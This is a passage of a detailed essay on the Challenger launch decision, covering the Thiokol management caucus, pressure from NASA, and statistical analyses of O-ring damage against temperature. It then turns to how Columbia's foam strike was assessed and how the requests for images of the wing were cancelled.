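Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately. Thiokol's people in Utah muted the line at about 10:30 and kept it muted for about half an hour. About ten engineers were in the room with four managers: Mason, Kilminster, Lund and Cal Wiggins, who ran the space division.

According to Boisjoly, Mason began by saying they needed to make a management decision. Thompson walked up to the managers, put a pad in front of them and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the 53°F and 75°F flights to argue that the colder flight had been much worse. Each engineer stopped when he felt he was not getting through.

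The managers had one argument that Thiokol had not made on the call. In tests, O-rings had still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of them, which Mason described as about three times the erosion on the cold flight, 51-C. (It was less than two and a half times the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint, which occurred on the second shuttle flight.) They also reasoned that if the primary ring failed, the secondary was in position to seal. Sally Ride objected at the hearing that the joint's Criticality 1 rating did not allow anyone to count on the secondary. Mason said that nobody had discussed the rating that night.

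Mason could see that the room would not agree, so he polled only the managers. According to Boisjoly, Mason turned to Lund, who had presented the advice against launching earlier that evening, and asked him to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund then voted with the other managers to launch.

Mason said the decision called for judgement because nobody could calculate how much the cold would slow the ring. But how a rubber seal behaves in the cold is an engineering question even when the data are poor, and Mason had agreed in earlier testimony that Boisjoly and Thompson knew the most about the seals. When Rogers asked Mason whether his words had put pressure on a subordinate, Mason replied, "I hope not, but it could be interpreted that way."

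Mason also said he had sensed that some engineers supported the launch, and named two in the room, including Jack Kapp, who had co-signed Boisjoly's warning memo in July. Boisjoly said that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching, before or after the caucus. Both could be right, because Mason had not asked the engineers for their views and admitted that he was partly judging people by their manner.

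At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out the new position from a notepad. Thiokol was still concerned about the cold, but it considered the data inconclusive and recommended launching. The new advice included no minimum temperature. Mason told the Commission that the managers had considered only the forecast O-ring temperature of 29°F and had not looked for a threshold. When Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody spoke up.

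Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. As the company's representative at the launch, McDonald expected to have to sign it, and he refused. Kilminster signed instead and faxed the page at about 11:45. McDonald later objected to reports that his boss had overruled him. He said he had chosen not to sign because he thought the decision belonged to the engineers who understood the problem.

### Who had to prove what

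Thiokol's people normally had to prove that their hardware was ready. McDonald said that Marshall's reviewers had always questioned him closely, even about very minor defects, and that they were right to. On 27 January he found that the burden of proof had moved to those who wanted to wait.

Lund said the same when Rogers asked why he had changed his mind. He said he and his colleagues had ended up "trying to find some way to prove to them it wouldn't work", but could not. "I should have detected that, but I did not," he said. Boisjoly quoted a colleague as saying that the engineers at the meeting had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer in the room, called this a totally new experience.

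Richard Feynman pointed out that no engineer could have met that standard. The two boosters had six field joints, and five of them held. If Boisjoly had claimed to prove that the cold would make the joints fail, he would have been wrong about five of them. He believed that the cold had raised the probability of failure to an intolerable level. That is a good reason to wait if the other side has to prove that the launch is safe, but it is not enough if the objectors have to prove that the joint will fail.

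Kilminster and Mulloy disputed this description. Kilminster said that NASA had only asked Thiokol to look at the data again. Mulloy said that he tested the logic of every recommendation, for or against flying, and that there had been no reversal. He was right to question the engineers' reasoning, and their case had gaps. But both sides agreed that the evidence remained unclear, and questioning does not settle what to do in that situation. Lund had first treated the uncertainty as a reason to stay within past experience, and then, after the caucus, Thiokol gave it as a reason to launch.

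### The NASA managers' defence

Mulloy and Hardy had several good points. No witness testified that NASA had ordered the caucus, and Mulloy and Hardy did not hear the discussion because the lines were muted. Some Thiokol witnesses said NASA had asked them to reconsider the data, but that is a normal request. When Thiokol rejoined the call, its authorised manager recommended launching, and nobody on the line objected.

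Hardy's promise also gave Thiokol a veto. Mulloy said he could not have gone ahead without Hardy's recommendation, and Hardy had told everyone he would not go against the contractor. On this account, Challenger would have stayed on the pad if Thiokol had kept to its first recommendation. Mason told the Commission he understood that he and his colleagues were in effect deciding whether to launch. Lund was less sure, saying he couldn't predict what NASA would do because it had not accepted the company's first recommendation.

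Mulloy also had a reason to be surprised. After the cold flight of January 1985, he had asked how low temperatures affected the joint, and Thiokol had cleared the next flight without asking for a temperature limit. The shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. Hardy said the discussion was no different from many other preflight discussions and that anyone could have spoken.

Their claim that this was a routine Level III matter that broke no launch rule is weaker. Mulloy himself testified that the rules set a minimum air temperature of 31°F, and McDonald had passed on a forecast of 26°F for the planned launch time. The launch slipped by two hours, and by then the air had warmed to 36°F. Mulloy also told the Commission that the joint had a working backup at ignition and was therefore "1R", although its official rating had been Criticality 1 for three years. Hardy said that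 none of the advisers he consulted during the caucus disagreed with his reading of the data. General Donald Kutyna, a Commission member, replied to a similar claim by pointing out that Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer on the call, had held the opposite view.

While Thiokol was off the line, McDonald argued with Mulloy at Kennedy about what the 40°F limit meant. Mulloy said it applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because so much fuel would barely cool even if the outside of the motor was extremely cold for hours. After reading the specification, McDonald conceded that Mulloy had interpreted it correctly. But Lund confirmed that nobody had ever fired a full-size motor below 40°F, so the specification gave no assurance that the seals would work.

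### How much pressure was there?

McDonald said he had "no doubt" that he felt pressure, and mentioned the remarks by Mulloy and Hardy. Russell also felt pressure, and Boisjoly thought his managers were under a lot of it. The managers who made the decision played it down. Mason said there was some pressure but no more than usual, and Kilminster said he had not felt a significant amount. In a later interview, Mason suggested that NASA's comments had probably affected the engineers more than the managers, who dealt with such things all the time.

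The managers' denials deserve some scepticism, since admitting to pressure would have meant admitting that they had let a customer change their advice on safety. Mulloy said he had found nobody outside Kennedy who heard him mention April, and he doubted that the remark went out over the phone line. But the day before Mulloy said this, Russell, who had been in Utah for the call, listed a remark about waiting until April among the comments that made him feel pressed. Press reports may have influenced his memory by then. The sequence of events is stronger evidence of pressure. Thiokol's managers had backed the advice against launching, NASA objected, and within half an hour the managers reversed the advice based on one additional argument. Mason could not remember any earlier case in which Thiokol had advised against a launch and NASA had wanted to go ahead.

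The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position "at the urging of Marshall" and "in order to accommodate a major customer". Thiokol had business at stake, as McDonald had been at Marshall the week before to negotiate a further contract. But no witness at the February hearing said that anyone mentioned contracts in the caucus, and Mason said the group did not discuss the schedule. He did say Thiokol was proud of having supported every launch so far and wanted to keep doing so.

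A report Boisjoly wrote in October 1985 suggests that Thiokol's managers were not afraid of losing the work. He complained that they apparently felt the programme "is ours for sure, and the customer be damned". He was angry about slow progress on the seals, so his description is not neutral, but it fits poorly with the idea that the company was anxious to please NASA. There is strong evidence that Marshall's reaction changed Thiokol's answer, but only circumstantial evidence that money was the reason. Lund's own explanation was that he had great confidence in the people at NASA, so when they rejected his reasoning he began to wonder what he had missed.

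### What the senior officials heard

Reinartz could have told Aldrich about the dispute at any point that evening. Lovingood had advised him to, and the plan after the first call was to go to Level II, Aldrich's level, if Thiokol recommended against launching. Thiokol did recommend against it, but Reinartz told nobody at Level II. When a member of the Commission asked, he confirmed that this had been his decision.

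| Official | What he heard before the launch |
|---|---|
| William Lucas, director of Marshall | At about 7 p.m., that Thiokol was worried about the seals. At about 5 a.m., that the matter was resolved; he also saw Kilminster's fax |
| Jack Lee, deputy director of Marshall | At about 8 a.m., that Thiokol had first advised against launching and then for it |
| Arnold Aldrich, programme manager (Level II) | Late that night, that the booster recovery ships were in trouble; a brief mention of ice |
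| Jesse Moore, head of space flight at headquarters (Level I) | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |
| Gene Thomas, launch director | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |

Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m., soon after the teleconference. The recovery ships were heading for shore in seas of up to 30 feet. Mulloy warned that NASA would probably lose the parachutes and some other parts. McDonald remembered him valuing them at close to a million dollars. Aldrich decided to go ahead anyway. Nobody told him that Thiokol's engineers had spent the evening arguing that the boosters might fail. McDonald came in partway through the call and assumed that the others had already discussed the seals.

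Lucas heard a much milder account of the dispute. He testified that Reinartz had described a concern among "some people" at Thiokol and a unanimous agreement that there was no problem. He also admitted knowing that Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F. Rogers asked whether it would have changed his view to know that Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight "almost to a man", and Lucas said he was certain it would. Kutyna told Mulloy that he himself would at least mention it to the pilot if he had just spent two hours arguing with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off.

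The Commission was troubled by Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems and try to resolve them internally. It believed officials who knew all the facts would very probably not have launched. This may be right, but it assumes they would have heard a full account. If Reinartz had told Aldrich only what he told Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and then withdrawn it, Aldrich might well have gone ahead with the launch.

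### Rockwell's warning about ice

That same morning, Aldrich did hear a safety warning from a contractor, but he went ahead anyway. Workers had left water running overnight to stop the pipes at the launch pad from freezing, and it had covered much of the tower in ice. Engineers at Rockwell, the main contractor for the orbiter, worried that ice would bounce or be sucked towards the vehicle at ignition and damage its tiles. Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's space transportation division, told his managers at Kennedy to make sure NASA understood that the company felt it was not safe to launch.

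Rockwell's message was much less clear when it reached the Mission Management Team at 9 a.m. Robert Glaysher, a Rockwell vice president, testified that he told the team Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered him saying that he did not disagree with NASA's analysis but could not give an "unqualified go", because of a small extra risk that nobody could quantify. NASA's engineers had calculated that ice falling from the tower would miss the orbiter, even in stronger winds. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director of shuttle engineering, said Rockwell had not sounded the way it usually did when it opposed a launch.

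The Commission agreed that Rockwell's advice was ambiguous and found that the ice did not cause the accident. It still called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable, because NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that flying was unsafe. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, had also noticed this change from NASA's usual practice of asking Rockwell to prove that a launch was safe. He said he never used the words "no-go" but did tell NASA that Rockwell could not prove this launch was safe.

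Rockwell's case shows that passing a warning up the chain is not enough if the warning is vague and the officials at the top expect the objector to prove the danger. The case also makes it less certain that Aldrich would have stopped the launch over the seals. His own engineers disagreed with Rockwell about the ice, and Marshall's senior engineers would likewise have told him that they disagreed with Boisjoly.

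### Nobody to appeal to

McDonald kept arguing after the teleconference ended. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he would cancel the launch because of the cold seals, the recovery ships and the ice. He said that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the conditions the motor was qualified for. By his account, they told him that these were not his problems and that they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

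McDonald was therefore appealing to the same two men who had just accepted the recommendation he opposed. He was "absolutely positive" that the dispute would reach Moore and Aldrich through the normal process, so he did not go over their heads. The Mission Management Team had invited calls about new problems, so in principle someone could have phoned. But this was weaker than a right of appeal, because nobody had a duty to hear a dissenting engineer separately from his company, or to hold the launch while they did. To see a need to call, McDonald would also have had to know that his message had gone no further.

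The engineers in Utah were in a worse position. Kilminster spoke for Thiokol, and Hardy had promised only that he would not overrule the company. Once Kilminster signed the fax, that promise no longer protected Boisjoly and Thompson, whose opinion had not changed. NASA had no procedure that required anyone to ask the engineers for their views. Rogers noted at a later hearing that Hardy and Lucas had both said they would not have supported the launch if they had known how many of the engineers still opposed it.

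## Did the data support the engineers?

Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, continued to think the engineers' evidence was too weak. *Case study*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, quotes him as saying in a later Netflix series, "The data was totally inconclusive." If he was right, the managers overruled a hunch that happened to come true, and it is harder to say what they should have done differently.

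The shuttle's full flight record supported the engineers better than their own charts did, but nobody had compiled it, and the engineers' presentation had gaps.

### What the engineers had

The engineers' main evidence was a comparison of two flights. On 51-C, in January 1985, Thiokol calculated that the O-rings were at 53°F. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints (known as blow-by) and left black grease along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. On 61-A, that October, the rings were at 75°F and gas again got past two of them, but the residue was light grey and covered arcs of only 30 to 40 degrees, according to Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) in *Representation and Misrepresentation*. Boisjoly concluded that the colder rings had let through much more gas.

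Two flights are little evidence, and the second could also suggest that the joints leaked in any weather. When he was asked for more data, Boisjoly said he had none, and that he and Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get measurements of the rubber's resilience. Boisjoly says in the Online Ethics Center's *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch* that the head of Thiokol's Utah operations gave him a scolding look for admitting this.

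Thompson had run a test in early 1985 in which he squeezed an O-ring by 0.040 inches between two plates and then moved the plates 0.030 inches apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. A real joint finished opening in about 0.6 seconds. Rings nearly always sealed on warm days, even though the 75°F result implied that they should fail. The test left out the gas pressure that pushed the ring into the gap during a launch. It showed that the rubber sprang back more slowly in the cold, but not how cold a joint had to be before it failed.

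Some of Thiokol's evidence favoured launching. The company had fired four motors on test stands with the rings at 47 to 50°F, and all the joints had sealed. Robison and colleagues accept this as evidence that the rings could work below 53°F, but say that the engineers trusted flight experience more than tests.

The 53°F limit was the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown, not an estimate of where the joint would fail. Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, told investigators from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that "we just don't know how much further we can go".

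### The flights without damage

The Commission found that managers had compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged O-rings. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights, and seven of these had damage in a field joint. Those seven show no obvious temperature trend, since the coldest and the warmest each had two damaged joints. But judging whether cold made damage more likely also requires the temperatures of the 16 flights without field-joint damage.

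The table adds the undamaged flights. It combines the Commission's list of damaged joints with the flight data in Simonoff (1999), *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger*.

| Calculated joint temperature | Flights with field joint damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F | 51-C (two joints) | 0 |
| 57°F | 41-B | 0 |
| 58°F | 61-C | 0 |
| 63°F | 41-C | 0 |
| 66–69°F | None | 6 |
| 70°F | STS-2, 41-D | 2 |
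| 72–73°F | None | 2 |
| 75°F | 61-A (two joints) | 1 |
| 76–81°F | None | 5 |

All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The Commission wrote three of 20, apparently counting the flight whose boosters sank.) If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence because it uses a temperature cutoff chosen after the results were known.

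In some retellings, the engineers made the mistake of plotting only the damaged flights, and *Case study* says they showed such a plot during the teleconference. According to Simonoff, two Thiokol employees produced that plot later to illustrate the reasoning before the launch. He adds that the charts Thiokol sent on the night of the teleconference were even less informative.

There is another possible explanation for the pattern. NASA's stronger leak test also damaged O-rings, and all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, a 1988 appendix on how NASA ranked risks, lists the pressure used for each flight. Of the 15 flights at 200 pounds, all four cold ones had field joint damage but only two of the 11 warmer ones did. Cold therefore seems to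 have mattered even when the pressure was the same. The appendix's statistical model also found a clear effect of temperature on erosion in field joints, and no significant effect of pressure. (The Commission's figure of 56 percent for field joint damage at 200 pounds looks too high, since six flights out of 15 is 40 percent.)

### How likely was a disaster?

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from earlier flights to estimate the risk that Challenger had faced. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no event (here, damage to an O-ring) changes with another quantity (here, temperature). The model assumes that each extra degree multiplies the odds of damage by the same factor.

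Simonoff fitted a model of this kind to the 23 flights and got

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

where p is the probability of damage to the primary ring in any one field joint, and T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. Each extra degree lowers the odds of damage by about 11 percent. At 53°F, p is 26 percent. At 31°F, the temperature these analyses use for Challenger's launch, the right-hand side comes to about 1.5. That means odds of 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82 percent. With six field joints, one would expect about five damaged rings.

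The 75°F flight, 61-A, fits this curve badly. Without that flight, the estimate for 31°F rises to 96 percent. One reason to treat it differently is that its field joint rings had blow-by but no erosion. But people on the call used this flight to challenge Boisjoly, so an analysis that left it out would not have persuaded them.

The Commission wrote that damage was almost certain below 65°F, but Simonoff's model gives only about an even chance of any field joint damage at 63°F.

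Damage to a ring does not mean the loss of a shuttle, so a risk estimate needs several more steps. The National Academies worked through them as an illustration:

1. The primary ring erodes. The appendix's own model puts this at 95 percent for each joint at 31°F.
2. Gas gets past the eroded ring. This had happened in 7 of 24 cases, or 29 percent, counting nozzle joints as well as field joints.
3. The gas erodes the secondary ring too. This had happened in 2 of those 7 cases, also 29 percent.
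4. The eroded secondary ring fails. This had never happened, so there was no record to use.

Multiplying the first three probabilities gives about 8 percent per joint, which must still be multiplied by the fourth, unknown probability. If that probability was one in four, the appendix's 90 percent range for losing a field joint somewhere on the vehicle is 1 to 12 percent. If an eroded secondary ring always failed, the same formula gives 4 to 40 percent.

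Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the probability of a catastrophic field joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced the minimum to about 2 percent, which is still very high for a vehicle carrying seven people. If the 2 percent figure is roughly right, the engineers' 53°F limit would have made the launch much safer but still dangerous.

None of these numbers is reliable in detail, because no shuttle had flown with its rings below 53°F. The estimate for 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest flight, and the data span only 28 degrees, so the model's assumptions determine the shape of the curve between 31°F and 53°F. The National Academies' 90 percent interval for erosion at 31°F runs from about 50 to 100 percent. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, call estimating at 31°F an "enormous extrapolation"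 and argue that logistic regression is the wrong tool for it. Their alternative combines the flight record with expert judgement, so its probabilities depend on how strongly the experts believe that temperature matters.

The flight record, Thompson's plates and the laboratory tests after the accident all suggested that cold made the joint worse, though how much worse is much less well established. Nobody had comparable evidence that the joint would work at 31°F.

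### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of data, thought the engineers understood the danger but failed to show it. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he criticised the 13 charts that Thiokol prepared for the teleconference. None showed temperature and damage for every flight, and they gave no information about the undamaged flights. Tufte drew the chart he thought they should have made, which plotted an index of O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. 51-C scored 11 on the index and 61-A scored 4. With the right plot or table, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". Tog agreed in *Tog on Software Design*, writing that Tufte's slide "would have saved the astronauts".

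Robison and colleagues replied that the engineers could not have drawn the chart because they lacked the data. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed the information he needed to find the cause of the leaks, including the air temperature at each launch, but he received none of it. On the night of the teleconference, the engineers knew the ring temperatures for only two flights. To calculate the others, they would have needed to know how long each shuttle had stood on the pad and in what weather.

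Boisjoly was defending his own conduct here, but his account is consistent with the Commission's finding that neither NASA nor Thiokol had analysed the full record. The engineers could hardly have done so in one afternoon, but the two organisations had had a year since 51-C. Tufte's criticism therefore applies more fairly to the organisations than to the people who made the charts.

The reply also argues that Tufte plotted the wrong thing. His index combined erosion, heating and blow-by, while the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal at all. A ring that has sealed can lose a little rubber and still hold, but if it has not sealed, gas streams past and removes the rubber, in Boisjoly's words, "much, much faster".

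This is a fair account of the engineers' argument, but it makes the statistics less favourable to them. Only 51-C and 61-A had blow-by in a field joint, so a plot of blow-by alone would show it on one of the four cold flights and one of the 19 warmer ones, too few to establish a trend. In its final recommendation, Thiokol called the temperature data "not conclusive on predicting primary O-ring blowby". That was correct about how often blow-by had happened, but the engineers were relying on how much worse the leak had been at 53°F and on what they knew about cold rubber. Tufte's broader index was still relevant, because the National Academies found blow-by in 29 percent of eroded field joint rings but only 1.5 percent of the others.

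Two other parts of the reply are less convincing. Robison and colleagues accuse Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures, but the Commission published calculated joint temperatures for all the damaged flights, and its own plot of the full record uses joint temperatures too. Robison and colleagues also say that the engineers believed no shuttle should fly until the joint was fixed, and proposed a temperature limit only because NASA had already decided to keep flying. That matches Bob Ebeling's wish to stop shipping motors, but not Boisjoly's 1986 testimony that he had been comfortable with flights within past experience.

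Even with the data, Tufte's chart might not have stopped the launch. Jerry Mason, who led the managers' discussion at Thiokol, told the Commission they had recognised that a cold ring might move more slowly and let some gas through. They decided to launch because they thought the joint could tolerate the damage. A plot showing that cold made damage more likely would mostly have confirmed what they had already accepted.

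The chart could still have helped. The warm flight would have looked like an exception instead of evidence against Boisjoly's argument, and Thiokol would have found it harder to call the temperature data inconclusive. Since George Hardy of Marshall had promised not to overrule Thiokol, the chart only had to persuade Lund or Mason. But Tufte had no good reason to be so sure that it would.

### What to do with a warning that has no number

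Better statistics would not have let Boisjoly prove that the seals would fail, and he agreed when Feynman made that point at the hearing. Later estimates of the risk to the whole launch would not have proved that it would fail either. If the risk was 13 percent, Challenger would probably have flown safely, and a manager who demanded proof of failure would have been entitled to launch.

Hardy suggested a better standard in his defence. Robison and colleagues quote him as saying that no sane person would "knowingly accept increased flight risk" to save a few hours. By that standard, managers needed to know whether waiting was likely to reduce the risk enough to justify the delay, even if they didn't know the exact risk.

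According to the 1989 estimates, waiting for 60°F would have reduced the chance of disaster by about 11 percentage points. Waiting was therefore worthwhile unless the delay was more than a ninth as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Even if the estimates are far too high and waiting would have reduced the chance by only one percentage point, NASA should still have waited unless the delay was at least a hundredth as bad as the disaster. It is hard to see how waiting about two days for warmer weather could have been that bad.

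Few engineering worries have had as much support as the one about the joint. The engineers could explain how the joint would fail, it officially had no backup, and the launch would be far colder than any before it. Waiting for warmer weather would also have removed the special danger with little downside. Engineers always have worries, though, and an agency that waited for all of them to go away would never launch. Rockwell's warning about ice on the pad, for example, would also have justified waiting, and the ice turned out not to matter. A vague concern about a part that had worked many times in the same conditions would deserve much less weight, especially if waiting would not help.

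The engineers could have made the decision easier by giving a rough estimate. The National Academies urged NASA to replace words such as "unlikely" with numerical ranges, even if those ranges were based on judgement, because two engineers could mean very different things by the same word. If Boisjoly had said the chance of losing the shuttle might be one in ten, managers could have disputed the number, but they would have had to say what risk they were willing to accept.

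The people who asked him to quantify the danger could also have told him that a rough judgement would do. He answered that he did not have the data, which he had been requesting for months. It was unreasonable to count the missing data against the engineers when their own organisations had failed to provide it.

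## Why did Columbia's engineers never get their pictures?

Boisjoly had no way to get his missing measurements on the night of the teleconference. But Columbia's engineers lacked a clear picture of the left wing, and the US military had equipment that could photograph a shuttle in orbit. Staff at NASA and its contractors asked for pictures three times in the first six days of the flight. On the seventh day, the chair of the Mission Management Team stopped the military's preparations, which had barely begun.

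The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reconstructed these decisions from e-mails, console logs and recordings of the management meetings, so this account relies much less on memory than the account of the Thiokol caucus does.

### How an unusual strike came to look familiar

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. At 9:30 the next morning, engineers at Marshall reviewing the launch footage saw a large piece of debris from the tank hit the left wing. No fragments passed over the top of the wing, so they concluded that the debris had struck below its front edge. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb, and they could not see what it had done. Of the five camera sites that tracked the shuttle, two missed the strike, one lost sight of the vehicle, one had a badly maintained, out-of-focus lens, and one showed only the upper side of the wing.

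United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, classified the strike as out-of-family. According to NASA's *Columbia's Last Mission*, a teaching case based on the board's report, this label covered anything outside the expected range or outside earlier experience. An in-family problem was one that NASA had already experienced, analysed and understood. But if something had exceeded the limits before, the shuttle programme could also approve it as in-family, even if nobody understood it.

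An out-of-family strike should have led to a "Tiger Team", a group that had set procedures and answered to the programme's managers. Instead, engineers from NASA, Boeing and United Space Alliance formed a Debris Assessment Team, led by Rodney Rocha of NASA and Pam Madera of United Space Alliance. The board thought the team had the right experts but a "fuzzy" charter. No senior manager directed its work, and its only guidance was to report by 24 January. In the board's view, the team's weak connection to the Mission Management Team was the main reason communication was so poor.

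Some managers had made up their minds before the team started. On the afternoon of 17 January, Ralph Roe, who headed the programme's vehicle engineering office, met Bill Reeves of United Space Alliance, and they decided that work on the debris strike could wait until after the holiday weekend. According to a log entry, their reasons included the toughness of the carbon panels on the wing's edge and an existing analysis indicating that the orbiter could survive one re-entry even with a pierced panel. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

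On Monday 20 January a manager in the Mission Evaluation Room, where engineers supported the flight, logged that the debris seemed similar in size to the piece that had come off STS-112 three months earlier. The Debris Assessment Team made the same comparison when it briefed the room's chief manager the next morning. The comparison was misleading because the STS-112 piece had a volume of about 240 cubic inches, while the board's best estimate for Columbia's is about 1,200, and the earlier piece had hit a booster instead of a wing. By 22 January someone had told Mark Erminger, a safety manager at Johnson, that the strike was "in-family", NASA's term for a problem it had seen before and understood.

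Calvin Schomburg, a tile engineer at Johnson and the expert managers trusted most, encouraged this view. He wrote on 21 January that the strike "should not be a problem", and he told managers that any tile damage would only need repair after landing. He was not an expert on the carbon panels, but nobody asked whether his confidence should extend to them.

NASA's decision to keep flying after STS-112 also made it harder to treat the strike as dangerous, because many of the same people had taken part in the review that accepted the foam. On 21 January Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, wrote to Ron Dittemore, the programme manager, that the review's rationale "was lousy then and still is". But she was mainly worried about the next launch, which she was due to help manage. NASA's rules would delay it if the foam turned out to be a serious unsolved problem.

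### What Crater predicted for the tiles

Boeing's analysts estimated that the debris had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second (511 miles per hour) and at an angle of less than 20 degrees. To estimate the damage to the tiles they used Crater, an equation that began as a way to predict damage from tiny meteoroids during the Apollo programme. Engineers adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985, and normally used it on launch day to assess small pieces of ice. The board gives it as

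p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6))

where p is how deep the debris goes into the tile. L, d and ρ₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. V is its speed at right angles to the surface, and V* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. S is the tile's compressive strength and ρ₂ its density. The number 0.0195 is a constant that engineers fitted to test results.

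For a given shape, density and speed, the equation predicts a depth proportional to the piece's diameter. Engineers had tested it only by firing projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches at single tiles, and the validated range stopped at a diameter of 2 inches. Nobody had tested larger pieces, because engineers did not believe that one could ever hit the orbiter. The analysis of Columbia's foam used a diameter of 6 inches.

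Crater predicted that the foam would go deeper than the tile was thick. If that was right, the strike had exposed the aluminium underneath, and hot gas might burn through it during re-entry. The Debris Assessment Team did not accept the result. In the tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the projectiles made, so engineers regarded it as conservative. The equation also did not account for the dense bottom layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. The team concluded that the foam would have stopped at that layer.

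These were reasonable arguments for small debris, but nobody had tested them for a piece this size. Columbia's foam had about 400 times the volume of the largest test pieces (the team believed at the time that it was 640 times). At the same density and speed, it would also have carried about 400 times the energy. An equation that exaggerates the damage from small pieces might exaggerate or understate it for a large one. The team therefore had no sound basis for replacing Crater's alarming result with a reassuring one, although the foam's size did not prove the alarming result right.

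The Boeing engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about using it on this piece of foam. Until then, more experienced engineers in Huntington Beach, California, had done or supervised this work, but Boeing was moving it to Houston. Nobody asked the California engineers to check the result. NASA had reason to expect trouble because a programme assessment in October 2002 had predicted that the move would increase the risk to shuttle missions until the end of 2003.

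### The estimate for the wing's edge

Columbia's fatal damage was in a carbon panel, and the team's estimate for the panels was even weaker. It came from 1984 tests with cylinders of ice 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long. Engineers ran the tests to find out how thick the carbon had to be, and they used ice because they considered it the only realistic threat to the panels. When the team applied the resulting equation to Columbia, it predicted that the debris would go through a panel if it hit at an angle of more than 15 degrees.

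Another group of analysts identified 15 areas the debris could have struck. It hit tiles in 12 of their scenarios and a carbon panel on the wing's leading edge in only one. The angle in that one was 21 degrees, steep enough for the equation to predict a hole. But foam is less dense than ice, so the team judged that foam would not go through at angles up to 21 degrees, which was just enough to rule out a hole in that scenario.

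The team was right that foam should do less damage than ice of the same size and speed, but no test showed how much less. This piece of foam was also so large that it weighed roughly 20 times as much as one of the ice cylinders. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the estimate, but the team did no other analysis of the panels and concentrated on the tiles.

After the accident, tests at the Southwest Research Institute showed that foam could breach a panel, according to Spaceflight Now's *Mission management team hardly discussed foam strike* (2003). The board argued that a strong safety organisation would have had the authority to test the panels before the flight.

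### Three requests and a 90-minute reversal

The engineers wanted pictures mainly because they did not know where the foam had hit, and some areas, such as the seal around the landing gear door, were much more vulnerable than most of the underside. The crew could not see the inner part of the wing's front edge from the cabin, so someone would have had to photograph it from elsewhere or go outside to look. Rocha e-mailed a manager on 19 January to ask whether anyone had told the crew to inspect the wing, but never got an answer.

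The table shows the three requests for pictures that the board identified.

| Date | Who asked whom | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, who chaired the group reviewing launch footage, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle programme manager at Kennedy | Hale called a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White of United Space Alliance asked Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration at Johnson | Austin called a Defense Department office that day, but said he was only gathering information |
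| 21 January | Rocha, for the Debris Assessment Team, asked Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate | Shack told him the next day that Roe's office was not asking for outside help |

In his e-mail to Shack, Rocha asked whether they could "petition (beg)" for help from another agency. Without better pictures, he wrote, the team's answers might range from acceptable to "horrible", with no way to narrow them down. During a flight, such a request usually went through the Mission Evaluation Room and the Mission Management Team to a flight controller, who would contact the military. The team went through the engineering directorate instead, largely because no mission manager was taking part in its work. As a result, programme managers saw the request as something engineers would like rather than something the mission needed.

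Hale's request went furthest. On the morning of 22 January he called a Defense Department representative at Kennedy, who contacted US Strategic Command within an hour. Planners there began looking for equipment that could take the pictures. Hale had not asked Ham's permission, and the representative did not normally handle such requests. But Hale also asked Phil Engelauf, a senior manager in mission operations, to arrange an official request, and Engelauf began to do so.

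The board pieced together what probably happened next. Austin told Ham about the calls he and Hale had made. She asked several managers, including Roe and Engelauf, whether they had a "requirement" for pictures, and they all said no. At 8:30 a.m., within 90 minutes of the request, a NASA liaison officer cancelled it, telling the military that NASA had found resources of its own. Ham later said she had not known that the Debris Assessment Team, which was analysing the strike, wanted pictures, but she had never asked the team.

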